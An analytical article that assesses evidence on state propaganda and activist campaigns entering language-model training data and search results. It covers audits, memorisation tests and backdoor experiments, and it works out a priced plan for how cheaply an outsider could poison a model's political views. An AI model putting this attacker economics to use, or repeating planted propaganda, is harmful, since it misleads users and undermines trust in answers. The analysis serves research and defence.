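Some larger counts of Pravda pages are probably wrong, because Pravda is also a common newspaper name. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains supposedly linked to the network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. About 29,000 more were in Nemotron, a curated training dataset from Nvidia. But the count begins in 2013, long before the English site existed, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known newspapers with Pravda in their names. In a footnote, Brandizzi classifies only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, so most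 of the rest may be ordinary journalism.

### Testing whether a model has learned a text

Developers may filter out a page in Common Crawl before training, and few publish their final datasets, so DFRLab looked for traces in a finished model. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has had no post-training and so continues whatever text it receives. The team gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

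A long exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. If a model had never seen an article but could guess each next token correctly half the time, it would reproduce 100 tokens in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No test, as most pages are newer than the model |
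| One RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not recovered |
| Glassbridge news sites | Pages with no article text | Not recovered |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Full text | Almost word for word |

The article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false Kremlin claim about US-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Reliable Russian News belongs to Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its pages, so the audit contains no evidence that any model has learned from that network.

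DFRLab takes the failure with Reliable Russian News as a sign that pages in Common Crawl don't always reach a model. That is true, but the text-completion test can't prove that this site's pages were left out of Llama's training data. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appear in it many times. Common Crawl had at least 17 copies of the RT article, while many of the Reliable Russian News pages may have appeared only once or twice. Llama could have been trained on those pages without being able to reproduce them.

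Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their sites load articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser, so the crawler saved empty pages, much like the empty advertising slots that Graf and colleagues found. The sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, and Llama could complete one promoting a documentary about the Iraq War. But press releases usually appear on many sites, so Llama may have learned this one elsewhere.

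A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't mean it will present the article's claims as true. It may have memorised the RT article along with several rebuttals. DFRLab did not test how Llama, or a chatbot based on it, answers questions about the laboratories.

### What the audit takes from the 250-document result

The October 2025 experiment showed only that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, in models that have had no post-training. DFRLab, however, cites it as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers of even very large (13B parameters) and highly capable models". The Llama model in the audit has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

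The audit also predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Backdoors that need a trigger are not evidence for this, but the false vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues planted offer some support, because they had a small effect without a trigger. The Pravda pages could plausibly have a similar effect on claims that few other sites discuss. Testing this would require an open model with newer training data, and ideally a second model trained on the same data without the Pravda pages.

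DFRLab also writes that only a full retrain can fix a model once propaganda is in its weights. Retraining is the surest fix, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences that Graf and colleagues studied.

Its advice to audit crawls and filter them before training is sound, and at least one developer already does this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes blocklists of known disinformation sites, plus filters for certain topics in Russian-language text. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on these topics, so the remaining text mostly gives the state's position. They believe no one had filtered training data this way before.

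### Chinese state media in training data

Waight and colleagues have much stronger evidence, because they traced state media from public datasets into commercial models. They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for long overlaps in wording between these articles and the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl.

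About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were presumably copies and quotations elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would leave most of the text in the training data. This may also explain why *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* classifies only 0.2% of Chinese pages as state media, since it identifies them by web address. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, but the two studies used different datasets and lists of sites, so the close match is partly luck.

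To see whether commercial models had trained on this material, the team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first half of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly exactly. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found they had memorised considerably more.

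### Further training on state media

The team then tested whether such text could change a model's answers. They continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, and ordinary web pages. After every 6,400 documents, they saved a copy, fine-tuned it on English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If there were no difference, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer 50% of the time.

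The result of nearly 80% after 6,400 scripted articles was thus the first they measured, and fewer articles might have had some effect. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text. Scripted news had the largest effect of the three.

The 80% is the share of comparisons in which the new answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a reversal. Some answers did reverse. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. A copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that China is autocratic.

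The shift was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over most to traditional Chinese characters and Japanese, and less to Korean. These writing systems share tokens with the simplified Chinese in the training articles, so the model partly applies the same learned associations to them. English answers also changed, but less.

These were favourable conditions for changing a model. Llama 2's original training included very little Chinese text to offset the new articles, which came last. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say it shows a plausible mechanism and don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The smallest amount they tested was still about 25 times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment.

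### Commercial models answer differently in different languages

If state media affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine human judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. The judges found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

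With an AI judge, the gap was larger for bigger models, at 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. It also appeared with questions from real users. The team then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. In the local language, models were generally more favourable to governments of countries with less press freedom. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency in newer models.

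None of these comparisons isolates the effect of state media. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without instructions, and censorship keeps critical pages out of the data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. The memorised phrases and the Llama experiment make that argument fairly convincing, though they can't show how much of the difference between languages comes from state media.

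The influence was also probably unintended, which makes it different from data poisoning. The Chinese government wrote these articles for people, and the team believes any effect on AI models has so far been a side effect. The influence also involved far more text than an outsider could easily publish. CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents, more than 12,000 times the number used in the gibberish experiment.

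### Propaganda that chatbots find by searching

Most reports of chatbots repeating Russian propaganda concern retrieval, or don't separate it from training. Heise's *Poisoning training data*, for example, reports that the company NewsGuard found ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and other chatbots repeating claims from the Pravda network. According to the article, the network hopes to influence both training data and live searches, and you can't tell from a repeated claim alone whether the chatbot got it from training or from a search.

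In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a study of web-searching chatbots. Its questions were about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream news barely covers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

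One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a plain yes to a reply that there was no evidence. The Russian reports dated from July 2026 and GDI asked in August, so the chatbots were repeating search results rather than something learned in training.

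The 70% includes answers like Claude's that warned the reader. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented 28% as true and Mistral 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. Those 128 answers may cover only 16 questions, if GDI asked each one eight times.

DFRLab suggests that developers can deal with propaganda in search results by blocking the sites responsible. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Other websites may have repeated the same claims, as happened with Chinese state media in CulturaX.

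*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* includes a more controlled test of retrieval, in which models were given articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates than GDI. Chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. The researchers attributed these references to gaps in credible coverage and saw little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models.

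The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because GDI deliberately chose subjects with such gaps. When reputable sites have covered a claim, a search usually finds a correction along with the propaganda. When they haven't, the propaganda may be all there is. The overall rate in a study is

overall rate = v × a + (1 − v) × b

where v is the share of questions about data voids, a is how often a chatbot repeats claims on those subjects, and b is how often it does so on well-covered ones. Suppose a is 70% and b is 2%, a figure invented for illustration. If every question concerns a data void, the overall rate is 70%. If only one question in 20 does, it is 5.4%.

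Differences in the chatbots, the dates and the definition of a repeated claim could also explain part of the gap. FDD (2026), a report from the US think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, instead counts how often chatbots cite state-aligned media, because researchers have no agreed standard for bias. A citation count can miss some influence, since GDI found that Claude sometimes used web pages without citing them.

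How often ordinary users see propaganda depends on how often they ask about data voids, which nobody seems to have measured. Neither the 5% nor the 70% figure is the rate for ordinary users. Even if the rate is low across all subjects, propaganda can be a serious problem on one, such as the fighting around a particular village.

### Activists who try to spoil training data

In 2026, opponents of AI began their own campaigns to feed it false information. In June, AI search results on DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president, JD Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the story partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members make up claims for AI models to pick up. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according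 to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

The rabies story was most likely another case of retrieval, though it is often described as poisoning. The same confusion surrounds a hoax that Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist published a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers don't collect new data, train a model and release it in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

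Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake US think tank, set up by an advertising firm with Israeli government money, that published about 100 reports in nine days to make chatbots more pro-Israel. Those reports would enter training data only if a developer later collected them and they passed the filters, so the column also overstates the risk when it warns that whatever a chatbot takes in becomes part of its training data.

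Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, does aim to affect model training. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project asks website owners to hide links to an almost endless supply of faulty code so that crawlers will collect it. According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the October 2025 result inspired the project by suggesting that a few documents can make a model worse.

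That result is a poor guide to what Poison Fountain can achieve, because it concerned a backdoor, whereas the activists want to damage models in general. Findings by Halder and colleagues suggest that the activists would need more faulty code as training datasets grow. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many website owners will take part or how easily developers can filter out the code. No published test has shown that Poison Fountain or r/poisonai has changed any model's weights.

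## What would it cost an outsider to tilt a model's politics?

An outsider has to publish far more text than the model needs, because most of it never reaches the training set. If the attacker wants n poisoned documents in the final corpus, and each attempt has a probability p of ending there, then

attempts = n / p

Graf and colleagues apply this to the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment. At their estimated probability of 0.13% for comments on other people's pages, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Allowing for a lower probability, they put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they think automated commenting could achieve.

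The 190,000 figure includes every crawled page, but only 3.4% of those pages have a comment section. An attacker who skipped pages without one would post about 6,300 comments. If the attacker also skipped pages that require an account, they would have to search more than 800,000 pages but would post the same number of comments. If moderation or the crawler's timing kept out half the comments, the attacker would need to post twice as many.

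### Documents or tokens?

This estimate treats a short comment as equal to one of the documents in the gibberish experiment. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much text. To match the token count, the final corpus would need to contain 8,400 comments. Dividing 8,400 by 0.0013 gives about 6.5 million pages, on which the attacker would post about 210,000 comments.

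Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but drew their lengths from the same range each time, so both numbers rose together. They guess that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poison, which suggests that the number of documents matters more, since a comment and a long document each supply one step. The kind of poison they used also suggests this. The model has to learn that gibberish follows the trigger, and it learns this from the first few tokens after the trigger. Later tokens may add little, because the gibberish before them already makes more gibberish likely.

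However, a short comment is a smaller part of its training batch and probably moves the weights less. A political claim may also need more text than a trigger. Training three small models would largely settle the question for gibberish: one with 250 long documents, one with 250 comments and one with 8,400 comments. Until someone runs that test, the range for a simple trigger is 6,300 to 210,000 posted comments.

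### Prices for three aims

The table below prices a simple hidden trigger, a slant tied to one name and a general shift of opinion. It rests on these assumptions:

- Machine-written text costs $5 per million tokens, which is what Alber and colleagues paid for their false vaccine articles.
- An article has 500 tokens, as theirs did on average.
- One crawled article in 80 reaches the final corpus, the average for web documents in Olmo 3.
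- A website holds 4,000 articles and costs $72 a year, made up of $12 for the domain and $5 a month for hosting.
- Finding pages and posting comments takes $1,000 of computing.
- The attacker's own time is free.

The website and computing prices are round guesses. For the slant tied to one name, the table uses 520,000 planted tokens, the number that moved the largest raw model 11 points towards one company in Graf and colleagues' experiment. For the general shift, it uses 150 million tokens, which is 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That corpus size is between those of Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4.

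| Aim | Needed in the corpus | To publish | Writing | Writing and publishing, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hidden trigger | 250 to 8,400 comments | 6,300 to 210,000 comments | $2 to $50 | about $1,000 |
| Slant tied to one name | 1,000 articles | 80,000 articles on 20 sites | $200 | about $1,600 |
| General shift of opinion | 300,000 articles | 24 million articles on 6,000 sites | $60,000 | about $490,000 |

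Websites account for most of the cost of the general shift. An attacker could save money by putting everything on a few large sites, but a developer could then remove it all with a few entries on a blocklist. An attacker could once buy control of images in a dataset for $60 a year, but that price doesn't apply to text.

The survival rate of one in 80 is probably too low for original articles. Many of the documents that the Olmo 3 team discarded were copies, including repeat captures of the same pages. If the team had not removed copies, about one document in 20 would have remained, and at that rate the general shift would cost about $120,000. But the crawler also has to find the articles. If it collected only one in ten, and one in 80 of those survived, the cost would be about $4.9 million. If text cost ten times the assumed price, the $490,000 estimate would rise to about $1 million, and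 slanting one name would cost less than $2,000 more.

Nobody knows whether 150 million tokens would shift a model's politics in general. The 0.001% rate comes from experiments on single subjects, such as vaccines or a pair of companies. If the effect depends on the rate, $490,000 would pay for slanting one name, and a general shift would cost more. Even in Olmo 3's smaller corpus, 300,000 articles would be only about 0.13% of the politically slanted documents.

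If a model's leaning instead follows the balance of its corpus, the attacker would have to offset Olmo 3's surplus of very roughly 65 million left-leaning documents. At a survival rate of one in 80, that would mean publishing 5.2 billion pages, more than twice as many as are in Common Crawl's October 2026 release. This would cost about $107 million at the table's prices and would be hard to do unnoticed. A propagandist with 150 million tokens to plant would probably do better to divide them among 150 narrow subjects, giving each the million tokens that Alber and colleagues used on vaccines.

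### Compared with real campaigns

The Pravda network, the largest known operation of this kind, would need nearly seven years to publish 24 million articles at its 2024 rate. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts that year's output at 3.6 million. Pulse Z cites a later peak of 23,000 articles a day, counted by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. At that rate, the network would still need almost three years.

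Much of the network's output would also be poorly suited to the purpose. According to DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*, the articles repurpose material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, and deduplication would remove many such copies. About 500 of the network's English pages might survive average filtering, which is one six-hundredth of the 300,000 articles in the table. That is half the number the table gives for a single name, and the pages are spread across many subjects.

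Another Russian operation may have published enough pages for a single name. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. According to a planning document from January 2026, one project created 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At the average survival rate, 2,500 of those would reach a corpus, although an English-only filter like the one for Olmo 3 would remove any in German. Outsiders can't check the number because the document doesn't name the websites, and the agency has reason to exaggerate to impress its client.

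The plan also set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Outsiders can't arrange to get articles into six pretraining runs a month, so "training" probably means getting chatbots to find the articles in searches.

### Costs that don't appear in the price

Wages would be the largest cost of the two smaller attacks. Three months' work by one person earning $100,000 a year would cost $25,000, which raises the total cost of slanting one name from about $1,600 to about $27,000.

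The attacker also has to wait until a developer has collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023 and Meta released the model in July 2024, so even the newest pages took about seven months to reach users. Someone hoping to influence an election would have to plant the text long before the vote, perhaps before the parties had chosen their candidates. The Pravda network's English site dates from 2023, but in April 2026 DFRLab wrote that the site's material might only then be reaching capable open models.

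During that time the attacker learns very little. Anyone can search Common Crawl's index to see whether it saved a page, but commercial developers keep their filters private, so mistakes such as Glassbridge's empty pages can go unnoticed for years. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies widely, "often by chance".

The attacker also can't choose which model to affect, because a comment or article goes to whichever developers happen to collect it. Someone who wants to change ChatGPT's answers may affect only a small open model that few people use, especially since smaller developers are more likely to rely on public crawls without strict filtering.

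Post-training may then remove most of the remaining effect, as it did in Graf and colleagues' largest model. More poison made no clear difference in that model, so buying more text may not make up for the loss. The table's price for slanting one name is therefore the price of shifting a model before post-training, a version most people never use.

Exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. The Social Design Agency's internal files leaked, and a web host suspended three imitation Wikipedia sites about Armenia that Baker and Bengani found. The Armenian prime minister, a target of false Russian stories, won his election decisively. A poisoning campaign is especially vulnerable to exposure because it works slowly. Propaganda in search results can influence readers within days, so it may have had some effect before anyone finds it. Poisoned pages must go unidentified until the developer finishes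 filtering, because a developer who knows the source can delete everything from it.

### The argument that the price is trivial

These costs are small for a government. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) describes US filings on a contract between Israel and a firm run by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. The work included shaping chatbot answers. The $490,000 in the table is about 1% of the contract's $46.5 million value, and the $4.9 million version is about 11%.

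States that already publish propaganda for human readers pay almost nothing extra to get it into training data. Chinese state media entered public datasets, apparently without anyone intending it. A government that noticed this could cheaply make its material more likely to be included by publishing plain web pages with a sitemap and varying the wording so that deduplication doesn't remove them.

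An attacker can also afford to fail often. Trying 100 narrow subjects would cost about $160,000 at the table's prices, and the attacker would come out ahead if a few of them worked. Once a page is in Common Crawl, it can stay available for years, and every developer who uses the old releases may pick it up. A single success could affect everyone who asks the poisoned model about the subject, and they would see no source that might make them suspicious.

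The text doesn't have to be false either. The Hanover Institute, a fake US think tank that published a burst of pro-Israel reports in August 2026, relied heavily on framing. According to Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, the Guardian found that 20 of the institute's 124 reports answered accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a final verdict. A filter that looks for falsehoods would pass such a sentence, and rewriting would probably preserve it.

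An activist group, a local party or one determined person could also manage the cheaper attacks, which cost about $1,600 and take a few months of spare time. Such groups tend to care about the subjects that are easiest to influence, such as a town council race or a regional dispute.

Post-training may remove less of the poisoning's effect than Graf and colleagues found. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived in models of up to 7 billion. A cheap attack needs only a reasonable chance of success to be worth trying.

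### The argument that influence is expensive

The Hanover Institute also supports the opposite view. Its 124 reports came to more than 560,000 words, or about 750,000 tokens, which would cost about $4 at the price in the table. But Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reports that US filings put the campaign's cost at $100,000, or about $800 per report if the money paid for nothing else. The text was almost certainly a tiny part of that cost. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Gault (2026) tested three of the reports with an AI-detection program, which classified everything but the bibliographies as machine-written.

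The results were mixed. Piro, the advertising firm that ran the campaign, said its own tests showed ChatGPT and other chatbots drawing on the reports. Novara Media asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions and found no use of the reports. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on the institute when asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral in the world, a question close to the title of one report. Wullman's Hebrew article for ynet, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), says officials concede that Israel has spent millions trying to influence chatbots, with unimpressive results so far.

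That campaign had advantages over poisoning, because Piro could ask the chatbots a question, see which sources they cited and revise the reports. Even so, Politico exposed the institute on 14 August, eight days after the first reports in the burst. Piro had registered the site with the US Justice Department as material distributed for a foreign government, so the case doesn't show how long a covert operation could stay hidden. At the average survival rate, only one or two of the 124 reports would have reached a training corpus.

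Other retrieval campaigns have been more successful. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. GDI found an even higher rate, about 70%, on thinly covered subjects. No comparable figure exists for propaganda that an outsider planted in training data.

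| | Planting text in training data | Planting pages for chatbots to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first effect | At least several months | Days or weeks |
| Feedback | Little until the model is released | Immediate, by asking the chatbot |
| Answers affected | Potentially any on the subject | Only those for which the chatbot finds the page |
| What ends the effect | A retrained or replaced model | Blocking the site, or better pages in the results |
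| Visible source | None | Often a citation |
| Measured effect of real campaigns | None from an outsider's campaign | From no use at all to about 70% of answers |

For someone who wants results this year, retrieval is clearly the better investment. A rough comparison is between the $27,000 for slanting one name through poisoning and the $100,000 for the Hanover campaign. At those prices, poisoning is the better buy if it achieves more than about a quarter as much. Present evidence makes it hard to justify assuming that it would achieve even that much, though poisoning could catch up if its effect lasted much longer.

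An attacker can, however, target both retrieval and training data. A chatbot may find an article in a search this week and a crawler may save the same article for training next month, so the money spent on a retrieval campaign could also cover an attempt at poisoning. A few pages that closely match users' questions may be enough for retrieval, while training data requires many differently worded pages that can pass a filter. Piro's method produced pages suited to retrieval. The Pravda network produces pages in bulk, but too many of them are copies.

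### The assumptions that matter most

A state's propaganda budget would cover slanting a single name whether text costs $5 or $50 per million tokens, and whether one article in 20 or one in 80 survives. Whether a small group could afford it depends much more on whether a model's beliefs respond to the amount of planted text or to its share of the corpus. Slanting one name would cost about $1,600 if the amount matters, and about $490,000 for a 15-trillion-token corpus if the share matters. The experiments on brand preferences suggest that the amount matters, but they don't settle the question.

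The low cost of planting a political opinion is a fair guide to the danger if post-training leaves the opinion mostly intact. But if post-training removes most of it regardless of how much text was planted, an attacker can't reliably slant the model on any budget. Developers could test this by planting a mild preference about an invented politician in a large model and measuring it before and after their normal post-training.

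The choice of subject may matter nearly as much. The argument that an attack would cost very little is strongest for little-known people and local disputes, but on those subjects the same attacker could probably reach users sooner through retrieval.
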